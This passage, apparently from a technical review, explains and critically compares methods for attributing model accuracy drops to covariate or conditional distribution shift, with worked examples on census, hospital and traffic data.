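The study used only 250 patients from the South, and the estimates can be very imprecise in small samples. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the outcome mechanism's true contribution was 0.169. With 1,000 cases, the mean squared error of the estimate was 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18, about as large as the contribution itself. With 50,000 cases, the typical error fell to about 0.04. The method doesn't come with confidence intervals, so a reader can't easily tell whether the error in a given estimate is large or small.

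In the insurance example, the graph has arrows from income and residence to insurance. The method assigns the whole 0.10 to the mechanism for insurance, because it treats each mechanism as a single player, however many parents the variable has. It can divide covariate shift among the features, but not the conditional term.

### The effect of a wrong graph

If the analyst reverses an arrow in the causal graph, a change in one mechanism looks like a change in several. Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which X causes Y and only the relationship between them changes. With the correct graph, the method attributed none of the change to X, but with the arrow reversed, it divided the change between the distribution of Y and the distribution of X given Y. As with a faulty domain classifier, the shares still sum to the total drop, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error.

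Ignoring the arrows can hide the change. Zhang and colleagues showed this with colored images of handwritten digits, where the color matched the label 85% of the time in the source. A network trained in the standard way relied on color, so its accuracy fell when they weakened that match. With the correct graph, the method attributed the fall to the distribution of color given the label. When they replaced the mechanisms with the separate distribution of each variable, the method attributed none of the fall to color, because each color was as common as before and only its connection to the label had changed.

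Comparing each variable's distribution separately can also attribute the drop to too many variables. If the original change is only in the age distribution, the distributions of all variables that depend on age change too, and the comparison divides the drop among age and those variables.

Data alone often can't determine which causal graph is correct. Standard discovery algorithms narrow the candidates to graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that if the data don't identify the graph, they don't identify the Shapley values either. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) needs only a causal ordering of the variables, and its estimator can tolerate errors in some of the fitted models. But *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still describes the basic method as applying when the assumed graph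 is correct.

### A hierarchical decomposition without a full graph

Feng and colleagues designed their decomposition for analysts who don't have such a graph. The analyst only has to divide the features into baseline variables W, such as demographics, and the remaining variables Z, such as diagnoses. The aggregate level consists of the three terms described earlier, for changes in W, in Z given W, and in the outcome given both. The detailed level divides the second and third terms among the variables in Z and leaves the baseline term undivided.

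To attribute conditional shift to a single variable, we need to define what it means for the outcome's distribution to change "only with respect to" that variable. We can't use the target's distribution of the outcome given W and that variable alone, because it ignores the other features and so would differ from the source's distribution even if nothing had changed.

Feng and colleagues solve this by keeping q(x), the source's probability of the outcome given features x, as an input. For a subset of variables s, the partial shift gives each case the probability of the outcome among target cases with the same W, q(x) and values of the variables in s. This resembles recalibrating an old risk score with a few extra variables. If the relationship between features and outcome hasn't changed, the probability stays at q(x), as it should.

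They then score how well this partial shift reproduces the actual change in the model's risk. Write R_s(x) for the model's conditional risk under the partial shift. The score is

v(s) = 1 − E_Q[(R_s(X) − R_Q(X))²] / E_Q[(R_Q(X) − R_P(X))²]

The score is a version of R², the share of variation that a regression explains. A score of 1 means the partial shift reproduces the change in risk exactly for every kind of case. The Shapley value then divides the score among the variables.

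In the insurance example, q(x) is 0.3 for everyone. With no variables in s, the partial shift gives everyone the target's average of 0.4. That is 0.1 too low for people with low incomes and 0.1 too high for the rest, so the numerator is 0.01. The actual changes in risk are 0.2 and 0, so the denominator is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02 and the score is 1 − 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Adding residence doesn't improve the score, while adding income raises it to 1. Half of the credit therefore goes to a general rise in risk, half to income and none to residence.

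These shares describe variation in the change in risk, so income's 0.5 doesn't mean that income accounts for 0.05 of the higher error rate. Squaring the changes prevents a rise in one group from canceling a fall in another, as can happen in the conditional term itself. But the score is undefined if there is no conditional shift, because the denominator is then zero.

A partial shift in the distribution of diagnoses given demographics changes the variables in s and keeps the others' dependence on them as it was in the source. This assumes that the variables in s come first causally, and the score penalizes that assumption when it fits badly. In a simulation where only Z₁ changed and Z₁ influenced Z₂, Feng and colleagues' method ranked Z₁ higher, while three simpler methods ranked Z₂ higher.

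### Debiased estimates and confidence intervals

The correction in Feng and colleagues' debiased estimators is easiest to see for the middle quantity of the two-way split, E_Q[R_P(X)]. An analyst could train a model r(x) to predict the loss on source cases and average its predictions over the target. The debiased estimate adds a second average, taken over the source:

average of r(X) over the target + average of weight(X) × (loss − r(X)) over the source

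The weight is the ratio of the target's frequency of x to the source's. In the two-group example, suppose that r wrongly predicts a loss of 0.2 in both groups, when the true values are 0.1 and 0.3. The first average is then 0.20. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the second average is

0.8 × 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.2 × 3 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.02

The total is 0.22, which is correct. Accurate weights remove the error in r. If r is accurate, the differences between loss and prediction average to zero, so errors in the weights don't matter. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. This product can shrink faster than 1/√n even when neither error does, in which case the usual confidence intervals become valid in large samples.

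The detailed scores are harder to correct because they compare cases with exactly the same source risk q(x). Feng and colleagues group the values of q(x) into 20 bins, derive a correction for the binned version, and estimate the Shapley values from randomly sampled subsets of variables. In simulations, their 90% intervals approached 90% coverage as the sample grew, but intervals from uncorrected estimates did not.

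The decomposition was applied to a model that predicts hospital readmission within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for general patients and 53% for patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from covariate shift. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, but only two diagnoses stood out in the decomposition, and both concerned drug use or mental health. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals showed that there wasn't enough data to rank the two diagnoses.

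The result was different for a model of public health insurance trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana, where accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. Most of that drop came from conditional shift, and annual income received significantly more credit than any other variable.

The variable whose relationship with the outcome changes most may not affect the loss most. In a simulation from an earlier version of their paper, Feng and colleagues reduced one variable's coefficient from 2 to 0.8 and changed another's from 0.4 to −0.4. Their method gave the second variable more credit, although its coefficient changed less. This is probably because shrinking a coefficient mostly makes outcomes less certain, while reversing its sign can make the opposite prediction correct.

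### A sparse correction to the source model

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the few features that could correct the model on the target. Their method, SGShift, leaves the source model h(x) unchanged and adds a correction:

g(E_Q[Y | X = x]) = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ

For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts probabilities to log-odds, and h(x) is on the same scale. The correction can also include combinations of features. SGShift fits the coefficients by minimizing the average loss on the target plus a penalty of λ(|δ₁| + … + |δₚ|), which makes many of them exactly zero. It attributes the shift to the features with nonzero coefficients.

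In the insurance example, the source model's log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 for everyone. The target's log-odds are 0 for people with low incomes and −0.85 for the rest. So the correction is +0.85 for low income, which the penalty shrinks somewhat, and zero for residence.

SGShift avoids fitting a full model to the target, which may have few cases. If an analyst instead trained separate models on the source and the target and looked for features that explain the difference between them, the errors of both models would affect the comparison. The difference could then seem to involve many features when the true change involves few.

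The model h may also need correction because it was never accurate. If h underestimates risk for older patients in both populations, SGShift would attribute a shift to age although nothing about age has changed. A variant called SGShift-A fits one correction shared by both populations and another for the target alone. It penalizes the shared correction less, so that the fit uses it first to account for old errors. This helps to the extent that the errors are the same in both populations.

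Another variant, SGShift-K, limits false discoveries with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no additional information about the outcome. SGShift-K selects a feature only if it contributes clearly more to the correction than its copy. Lyu and colleagues repeat this with many sets of copies and combine the results with a procedure that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level. This guarantee holds only if the knockoffs reproduce the features' joint distribution correctly. A false discovery here is a selected feature that the correction doesn't need, so a feature that corrects an old error in h doesn't count as one.

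To test whether the methods find the right features, Lyu and colleagues took three medical datasets and generated new outcomes with known changes. They compared SGShift-K with three other methods, one of which searches for regions where separately trained models disagree. They scored each method by AUC, which here measures how well it ranks changed features above unchanged ones. When few features had changed, SGShift-K scored between 0.86 and 0.99, while the best of the other methods scored between 0.76 and 0.83. When more than 60% of the features had changed, SGShift-K still scored between 0.82 and 0.95.

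Controlling false discoveries made the method miss more of the changed features. When few features had changed, at most 5% of SGShift-K's selections were false on average, but it found between 21% and 92% of the changed features. These tests somewhat favor SGShift, because Lyu and colleagues created the changes by altering the contributions of chosen features, which is the kind of change the method assumes.

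On real data there are no known answers, so Lyu and colleagues measured how many features the correction needed. They found 87 cases in which an income model trained in one American state did worse in another. In every case, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance with fewer than half of the features, and in many cases with fewer than 5%. They caution that this shows a simple correction works, and that the underlying change may still be complicated.

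### Time series

Liu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Going Beyond Static*, extend attribution to time series. They summarize each series by properties such as its average, trend and number of sudden breaks. They then score each property by computing the conditional term with that property left out of the features, so the score includes any change in the property itself.

They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from patients' last 24 hours of data and tested it on the first 24 hours. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 76.2%, and the trend in a nursing score for physical activity ranked highest. Each property's score also includes the conditional shift that remains when no property is left out, so the scores overlap and don't sum to the drop. In the insurance example, income and residence would both score 0.10, so this method couldn't identify which of them the conditional shift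 involved.

### Credit for a shift and the cause of a shift

The methods give different answers to the insurance example because they divide different quantities:

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Result in the insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A full causal graph | 0.10 for the insurance mechanism as a whole |
| Feng and colleagues | A division into baseline and other variables | Half of the variation for income, half for a general rise in risk |
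| SGShift | A source model and a form for the correction | A correction of +0.85 in log-odds for low income |
| Liu and colleagues | A list of features or time-series properties | 0.10 for income and 0.10 for residence |

Feng and colleagues' method and SGShift both single out income, but neither result shows that income caused the change. Suppose that whether people have public insurance depends only on whether their employer offers a plan, which the survey doesn't record. In both states, 60% of people without an offer have public insurance, compared with 20% of people with one. In the source, a quarter of people lack an offer at every income level, so the share with public insurance is

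0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30

In the target, three quarters of people with low incomes lack an offer, and their share is

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50

In the example, income has no direct effect on insurance in either state, and the effect of an employer's offer is the same in both. Only the relationship between income and offers differs. A larger sample would increase the statistical confidence of the methods' results about income. Zhang and colleagues' method would also report a change in the insurance mechanism if its causal graph left out employer offers. If the survey had recorded the offers, the whole drop would have been covariate shift.

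An unmeasured variable is one possible reason for a variable's high importance for conditional shift. Feng and colleagues note that the variable may also have a different effect in the two populations, or the populations may differ in measurement error or in how the outcome is defined. For Nebraska and Louisiana, they suggest that the same income may mean something different because the cost of living differs. Different eligibility rules for public insurance could also give income a high score.

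Lyu and colleagues compared COVID-19 patients from before 2022 with patients from January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. SGShift-K ranked respiratory failure first, with a negative correction, which means that respiratory failure predicted hospitalization less strongly than before. A biological explanation is credible because laboratory studies had found that Omicron infects lung cells less easily. But a change in how doctors recorded respiratory failure could have produced the same coefficient, and the method could not have distinguished between the two explanations. Lyu and colleagues describe SGShift as a test for predictive differences, not a way to identify direct causal mechanisms.

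## Finding where the outcome relationship changed

A model's conditional term is an average, so it doesn't show which cases had a rise in error rate. A term of 0.04 could mean that the error rate rose by 4 percentage points for every case, or that it rose by 40 points for a tenth of cases and not at all for the rest (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04). The team needs new outcomes from all cases if the rise is uniform, but mainly from the affected tenth if it is concentrated.

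Attribution to single variables may point to education without showing whether the change concerns all graduates or only those in certain jobs. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu et al.) proposes an algorithm that searches for regions, meaning ranges of feature values, where P(Y|X) differs strongly between source and target.

### The region-finding algorithm

Like DISDE, the algorithm needs features and outcomes from both populations. It has five steps:

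1. Weight both samples to the shared distribution, as in DISDE.
2. Train one outcome model, f_P, on the weighted source cases and another, f_Q, on the weighted target cases. Each estimates the probability of the outcome at x in its own population.
3. Pool the two samples, scaling the weights so that source and target count equally, and compute the disagreement |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| for every case.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts the disagreement from the features.
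5. Keep the leaves where the predicted disagreement is at least b, a threshold the analyst chooses.

A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Its prediction for each leaf is the average target value of the cases in it. A shallow tree uses only a few questions, so a person can read each leaf as a short rule.

The weights restrict the search to the common support. f_Q is unreliable where the target has almost no cases, so its disagreement with f_P there would not be evidence that P(Y|X) changed.

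Suppose the outcome is earning more than $50,000, and only managers with a degree earn differently in the two populations:

| Group | Share of the shared distribution | f_P | f_Q | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers with a degree | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Managers without a degree | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Others with a degree | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Others without a degree | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

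The average disagreement is only 0.04. If the tree separates managers from everyone else, the average is 0.2 among managers and 0 among the rest. Splitting the managers by education then gives an average of 0.4 for those with a degree and 0 for those without. With a threshold of 0.3, the algorithm keeps only the managers with a degree. If the tree had stopped after one split, no leaf would have reached that threshold.

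An ordinary regression tree suits this search because of how it chooses its questions. At each step, it picks the split that leaves the least variance within the two resulting groups. The total variance is fixed, so the same split also produces the most variance between them, which is

w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' shares of the cases, and m₁ and m₂ are their average disagreements. In the example, splitting by job gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.0064, and splitting by education gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.0024, so the tree splits by job first. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the standard criterion as equivalent to finding the largest discrepancy between the two groups.

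The shares also matter. A split that isolates 1% of cases with a disagreement 0.5 above the rest gives about 0.0025, while an even split with a difference of only 0.11 gives 0.0030, so the tree uses the even split. A tree with few levels may never isolate a very small group, even if the relationship there has changed completely.

### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues tried the algorithm on census data. They trained models on data from 20,000 people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000, and applied them to people in Puerto Rico. The accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, fell by 10.3 points. DISDE attributed 89% of that drop to conditional shift.

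With XGBoost as the outcome model, the algorithm found a region of college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked 35 to 49 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment. With a neural network, the region consisted of college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked at least 36 hours a week in any occupation. The two regions overlap a great deal, which suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on the choice of model. The age cutoffs and the list of occupations are less reliable, since they changed with the model.

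The region's location may partly depend on the scale the algorithm uses to measure disagreement. About 41% of the people in the California data earned more than $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. If only 10% of some group earned that much in California, and fewer did in Puerto Rico, the disagreement for that group could not exceed 0.1. It could be much larger for full-time workers with degrees, because more of them earned that much in California. A measure based on log-odds, such as the one in SGShift, could rank the groups differently.

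Liu and colleagues then tested whether the region was a good place to collect data. They added 250 labeled cases from Puerto Rico to the California training data, drawing them either at random from the whole population or only from the region found with XGBoost. They did this for logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM, which is similar to XGBoost. Adding cases from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding random cases. They repeated the comparison with 100, 200 and 300 added cases, and data from the region helped again.

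Adding 250 cases, little more than 1% of the training data, could plausibly make a difference. A model trained in California predicts high incomes for many people in the region, so each new case there is likely to be informative. A random sample would include many people whose incomes the model already predicts well. But the comparison doesn't count the labeled cases needed to find the region. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 cases from the places where they deployed the model, Puerto Rico and South Dakota. A team with that many outcomes could train on all of them. The experiment also has no comparison with cases drawn from where the California model makes the most errors, which would be an easier rule to follow.

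They call the case study a heuristic vignette, not a rigorous analysis, and describe the sampling results as preliminary. They also used the region to choose English proficiency as a feature to add. They warn that decisions based on a region should also draw on background knowledge, and that collecting more data on a marginalized group can raise privacy concerns.

### Noise, missing outcomes and the deployed model

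Disagreement is an absolute value, so errors in f_P and f_Q tend to increase it instead of canceling out. Suppose P(Y|X) is identical in the two populations, and the errors in the two estimated probabilities are independent and normally distributed. If their standard deviations are 0.05 for the large source sample and 0.15 for the small target sample, the average disagreement is about 0.13. The errors are usually largest where target cases are scarce, so the tree may select a region because of that scarcity.

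Overfitting makes this worse because the algorithm as written computes the disagreement on the same cases it used to train the two outcome models. Like an overfitted domain classifier, an overfitted f_Q gives its training cases probabilities near 0 or 1, so it disagrees with f_P even where both populations follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues found that XGBoost and LightGBM overfit f_Q in the experiments with 100 to 300 target cases, so they used a random forest instead.

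They also suggest a version that doesn't need f_Q. The tree would predict |Y − f_P(X)|, the distance between a target case's outcome and the source model's probability. But this distance is also large wherever outcomes are hard to predict. If half of a group earns more than $50,000 in both populations, f_P is 0.5 and the distance is always 0.5. In a group where the share falls from 90% to 60%, the average distance is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so the tree would rank the unchanged group higher. Subtracting the average distance among similar source cases would correct this, leaving 0 for the unchanged group and 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24 for the other.

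The algorithm provides no p-value or confidence interval for a region, and the analyst can't get a valid one by testing the region on the cases that produced it. Holding some cases back for testing leaves fewer for finding the region. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradeoff for methods that look for any local change in a distribution. Methods that group cases without considering which period each came from tend to choose poor groups, while those that use the period choose better groups but have few cases left to test each one. The paper's alternative scores each case separately and needs only a small calibration sample. But in a photograph benchmark where the change was subtle, the direction a fish faced, no method beat chance until the sample reached 500 images, 98 of them affected. The paper's method also doesn't separate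 conditional shift from covariate shift.

Finding where the outcome relationship changed requires outcomes from the target data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the music streaming example, Leest and colleagues estimated the model's performance without new outcomes by reweighting old cases to match the new features. The estimate was accurate when the mix of subscribers had changed but much less accurate after the database fault, and the features alone could not show which had happened.

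Tree-based methods that work without outcomes therefore can't show where the outcome relationship changed. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses trees to explain why a model's average prediction changes. In one example, a breast cancer model's average predicted malignancy was 25.3 points lower for later cases than for earlier ones, largely because more of the later cases had a low score for one feature of the cell nucleus. A fixed model's average prediction depends only on the mix of cases, so conditional shift doesn't change it.

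Finally, the region-finding algorithm doesn't use the deployed model, so the model's losses may have fallen in a region it finds. In the example above, a model that predicts high incomes for managers with a degree has an error rate on that group that rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose instead that the share of a group earning more than $50,000 falls from 45% to 5%. The disagreement is again 0.4, but if the model predicts low incomes for this group, its error rate falls from 0.45 to 0.05. Changes of this kind are quite possible in Puerto Rico, where incomes are lower than in California. The deployed model's losses are therefore worth checking in any region with a large change in P(Y|X).

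### Testing whether any subgroup got worse

Singh and colleagues search for groups in which the deployed model's loss has risen, and test the result on separate data. In their framework, SHIFT, an expert sets the minimum group size, ε (as a share of each population), and the minimum rise in loss, τ. The null hypothesis for conditional shift is that no group that large has a rise above τ. In other words, for every group A of sufficient size,

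E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X) | X in A] ≤ τ

This is the conditional term computed within one group, using the target's mix of cases. If the test rejects the hypothesis, there is evidence that conditional shift has raised the loss by more than τ in at least one group. A parallel test covers covariate shift within groups, with the null hypothesis

E_Q[R_P(X) | X in A] − E_P[R_P(X) | X in A] ≤ τ

Nobody can check every possible group, so the procedure for conditional shift uses one part of the data to propose a group and the other part to test it:

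1. On the training part, fit models of the outcome in each population and use them to estimate R_P(x) and R_Q(x).
2. Put every x where the estimated rise, R_Q(x) − R_P(x), exceeds τ into the candidate group.
3. On the held-out part, estimate the average of R_Q(X) − R_P(X) − τ over the target, counting cases outside the group as zero.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if this average is significantly greater than zero.

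If managers with a degree make up a tenth of the target and τ is 0.05, the average in step 3 is 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.05) = 0.035. If noise in the fitted models had instead produced a candidate group where nothing had changed, the held-out cases would show no rise, and subtracting τ would make the average negative. Step 3 also corrects for errors in the fitted models, using the same kind of debiasing as Feng and colleagues' decomposition. Singh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the test has the chosen false alarm rate in large samples.

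The test can still miss a real decline if the group selected using the training part is a poor choice, so failure to reject is not evidence that every group is safe. The size requirement also doesn't guarantee overlap within a group. A group can be common in both populations even though some of the feature values inside it occur in only one, and for those values the analyst still has to extrapolate R_P or R_Q.

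SHIFT's groups are harder to interpret than Liu and colleagues' leaves, because a candidate group is whatever set of cases the fitted models pick out. Singh and colleagues summarize the group afterwards with simple rules, but the p-value applies to the original group, which the rules only approximate.

If a test finds a harmed group, SHIFT checks whether a shift in one or a few variables is enough to explain the harm. For conditional shift, it uses the same partial shifts as Feng and colleagues. The null hypothesis is now that the partial shift accounts for the rise in every group, to within τ. SHIFT flags a set of variables when it fails to reject this hypothesis. If the true shift is among the candidates, SHIFT flags it with at least 95% probability in large samples at a 5% significance level. Rejection is less likely in a small sample, so SHIFT can also flag irrelevant variables. An expert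 has to decide which of the flagged variables are responsible.

### What the subgroup tests found

Singh and colleagues first simulated a conditional shift among cases with extreme values of one of ten features. With 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected the shift in 56% of simulated datasets, while two general-purpose tests for differences between distributions detected it in 26% and 6%. A change confined to a small group can therefore go undetected even in a fairly large dataset.

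They then applied SHIFT to a neural network that predicts public health insurance, trained on 3,166 people in Nebraska and used on 12,000 in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall. The conditional test detected a group that made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, and accuracy in that group fell by 19.4 points. The change was therefore widespread, but worse in about half of the population. When they divided the 34 features into five categories, a shift involving demographics was enough to explain the decline.

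Next, they used these results to update the model. The targeted update changed predictions only for the detected group, using only the demographic variables. They compared it with retraining the model for everyone on all variables, and measured performance by AUC, here in percent:

| Model | All of Louisiana | Group where the original model declined | Group where the retrained model declined |
|---|---|---|---|
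| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update has the highest figure in every column, but the evidence for its advantage is weak. Its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of full retraining both for Louisiana as a whole (72.8 to 76.8 versus 71.0 to 75.0) and in the last column (46.8 to 83.6 versus 24.6 to 59.2). The last column also favors the targeted update by design, because it shows a group selected because the retrained model performed poorly on it. Still, it illustrates the risk that retraining for everyone can improve the average while harming some people.

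In the other case study, Singh and colleagues found a fault in the data. They trained a model of hospital readmission on 7,468 patients at an academic hospital and applied it to 6,515 at a safety-net hospital, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in the group that the covariate test detected, which made up 41.8% of the target. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both covariate shift and conditional shift. The tests could not identify the reason, but they led the researchers to suspect that the variable meant something different at each hospital. The researchers then found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records in different ways. After they corrected it, the covariate test was no longer significant.

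### Audits with very few labeled cases

SHIFT needs thousands of outcomes, and for some systems each outcome requires an expert's judgment. A newer method from the same laboratory, described in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), lets the analyst choose each case after seeing earlier results and stop at any time. It tests the hypothesis that every group above a minimum size reaches a required level of performance.

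The test works like a series of bets against the system. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and picks a group that may be failing. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that the group's true accuracy is 60%. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.17 = 2.35, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83 = 0.72. The stake is about 14 after five errors and five correct answers, and a sixth error raises it to about 33. If every group met the requirement, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%, however the auditor chose the groups and whenever the auditor stopped. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis that every group meets the requirement after only 11 cases.

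Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories without being told in advance which they were. In their experiments, the tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases.

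They also test whether a system has passed an audit, but how strong a pass is as evidence depends on the auditor's skill. In simulations where the system had a known weakness, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it because they rarely sampled the cases that would expose the weakness.

This method examines one population at a time, so it can't establish conditional shift by itself. A group may fall below 83% in the target because the outcome relationship changed, or because the model was never accurate for that group. To tell these apart, the analyst needs the model's losses on comparable source cases.

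## How often conditional shift dominates in tabular data

Most of the studies described so far compare one source with one target, so they don't show how common conditional shift is. *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses that question with WhyShift, a collection of real distribution shifts in tabular data. The paper's August 2025 revision covers 8 datasets and 172 source-target pairs, and compares 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Conditional shift was the most common type, although most machine learning research on distribution shift concerns covariate shift.

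The revision's abstract gives no percentage. The figures for individual pairs come from the 2023 version, which also introduced Liu and colleagues' region-finding algorithm. That version covered 169 pairs from 5 datasets, so the total number of pairs has hardly grown since.

### Five datasets and seven pairs

Three of the five datasets come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a person aged 18 to 35 lives at the same address as a year earlier, and whether a low-income person has public health insurance. The other two concern traffic, and the tasks are to predict whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes and whether an accident causes a long delay. Liu and colleagues arranged the data into 22 settings, each with one source, such as California, and up to 50 targets, such as the other states.

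For each pair, they trained XGBoost on the source, measured its drop in accuracy on the target and divided the drop with DISDE. They added the two covariate terms together. The conditional share is the conditional term divided by the whole drop. They examined seven pairs most closely:

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
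| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

These targets cover a wide range of conditional shift by design, so the table doesn't show how often each share occurs. The last pair is artificial. Its source and target are both samples of Californians, but 80% of the source comes from the younger age group and 80% of the target from the older one. Among people of the same age with the same other features, the relationship to income should be the same in both samples. The correct share for conditional shift is therefore 0%, which makes this pair a useful check on the decomposition.

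### Two figures for the same result

According to the 2023 paper's introduction, conditional shift was the main reason for the accuracy drop in 80% of 169 pairs that lost more than 8 points. According to its results section, conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of those pairs and over 60% of the drop in 70.2%.

The appendix explains part of the discrepancy. It gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in the seven settings, regardless of the size of their drops, and applies the 87.2% only to pairs that lost more than 8 points. The arithmetic supports this, because no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 47 pairs, of which 41 would have a conditional share above 50% and 33 would have one above 60%.

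The 80% may come from a larger count in the same appendix, which covers all 22 settings and every pair that lost more than 5 points. Adding up its rows gives 280 pairs out of 350 in which conditional shift dominates, which is exactly 80%. But one row must contain an error, because it lists 31 pairs for accidents in California, and that setting had only 13 target states. Leaving out that row and the two artificial settings gives 271 pairs out of 317, or 85%:

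| Task | Pairs with a drop over 5 points | Pairs where conditional shift dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 69 | 67 |
| Change of address, between states | 99 | 84 |
| Public insurance, between states | 115 | 104 |
| Public insurance, between years | 4 | 0 |
| Taxi rides, between cities | 5 | 4 |
| Accident severity, from Texas | 7 | 7 |
| Accident severity, from Florida or Minnesota | 18 | 5 |

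The differences between datasets are more informative than the choice between 80% and 87%. Conditional shift dominates in 90% of the pairs that compare census data from two states, but in only 16 of the 30 pairs in the taxi and accident data. The accident results also depend heavily on the source state. Conditional shift dominates in all seven pairs from Texas, while covariate shift dominates in most pairs from Florida and Minnesota. Covariate shift is also larger in the faulty row for California.

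In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same decomposition to every pair of states on the three census tasks, 7,650 pairs in all. They concluded that these shifts consist mainly of conditional shift. However, their plots show only 500 of the 2,550 pairs for each task, those with the largest conditional terms. Conditional shift would look dominant in such a selection even if it were weak in most pairs.

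Another of their results suggests that strong conditional shift is concentrated in a minority of pairs. On the insurance task, they took a neural network trained on the source and trained it further on 32 labeled cases from the target. Its F1-score rose by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the most conditional shift, but by only 1.2 points across all 2,550. The average gain in the other 2,050 pairs was therefore about

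(2,550 × 1.2 − 500 × 5.4) / 2,050 = 0.2 points

A weaker shift may also be harder to correct with 32 cases, so this small gain doesn't prove that the relationship between features and insurance was nearly the same in those pairs.

### Does accuracy on the source predict accuracy on the target?

A team without outcomes from the target would naturally pick the model with the highest accuracy on the source. Research on image classifiers supports that choice, because it finds that target accuracy rises almost linearly with source accuracy across many models. This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. Liu and colleagues tested whether it also holds in their seven pairs. They trained 22 algorithms in 200 configurations each and fitted a line that predicts a configuration's target accuracy from its source accuracy. The line's R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that it explains.

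In the two pairs where covariate shift dominates, R² was 0.75 (insurance in New York) and 0.84 (younger to older Californians). In the five pairs where conditional shift dominates, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.51.

There is a good reason to expect such a difference. If only the mix of cases changes, the pattern a model learned on the source is still correct, and a model that learned it more accurately should usually do better on the target too. If the relationship between features and outcome changes, some of what the more accurate model learned is no longer true. Average accuracies for six standard algorithms, in percent, show the contrast:

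| Algorithm | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | Mississippi | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.3 | 66.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Support vector machine | 75.4 | 67.4 | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| Neural network | 77.0 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Random forest | 78.5 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 72.0 |
| XGBoost | 79.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| LightGBM | 79.1 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 71.3 |

The ranking of the algorithms is the same in both years in New York. But the three that did best in Mississippi did worst in Hawaii, so a team that chose by source accuracy would have ended up with one of the worst models. (These are averages over the ten best configurations of each algorithm, which is why the drops for XGBoost differ slightly from those in the earlier table.)

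Still, the conditional share predicts R² poorly among the five pairs where it is high. Taxi rides have a conditional share of 100% and an R² of 0.51, while accidents have a share of 60% and an R² of 0.04. R² also depends on how much the configurations differ in source accuracy, since a few very inaccurate ones can make a line fit well. With only seven pairs from several tasks, one of them artificial, it's hard to separate the effect of the type of shift from the effect of the task.

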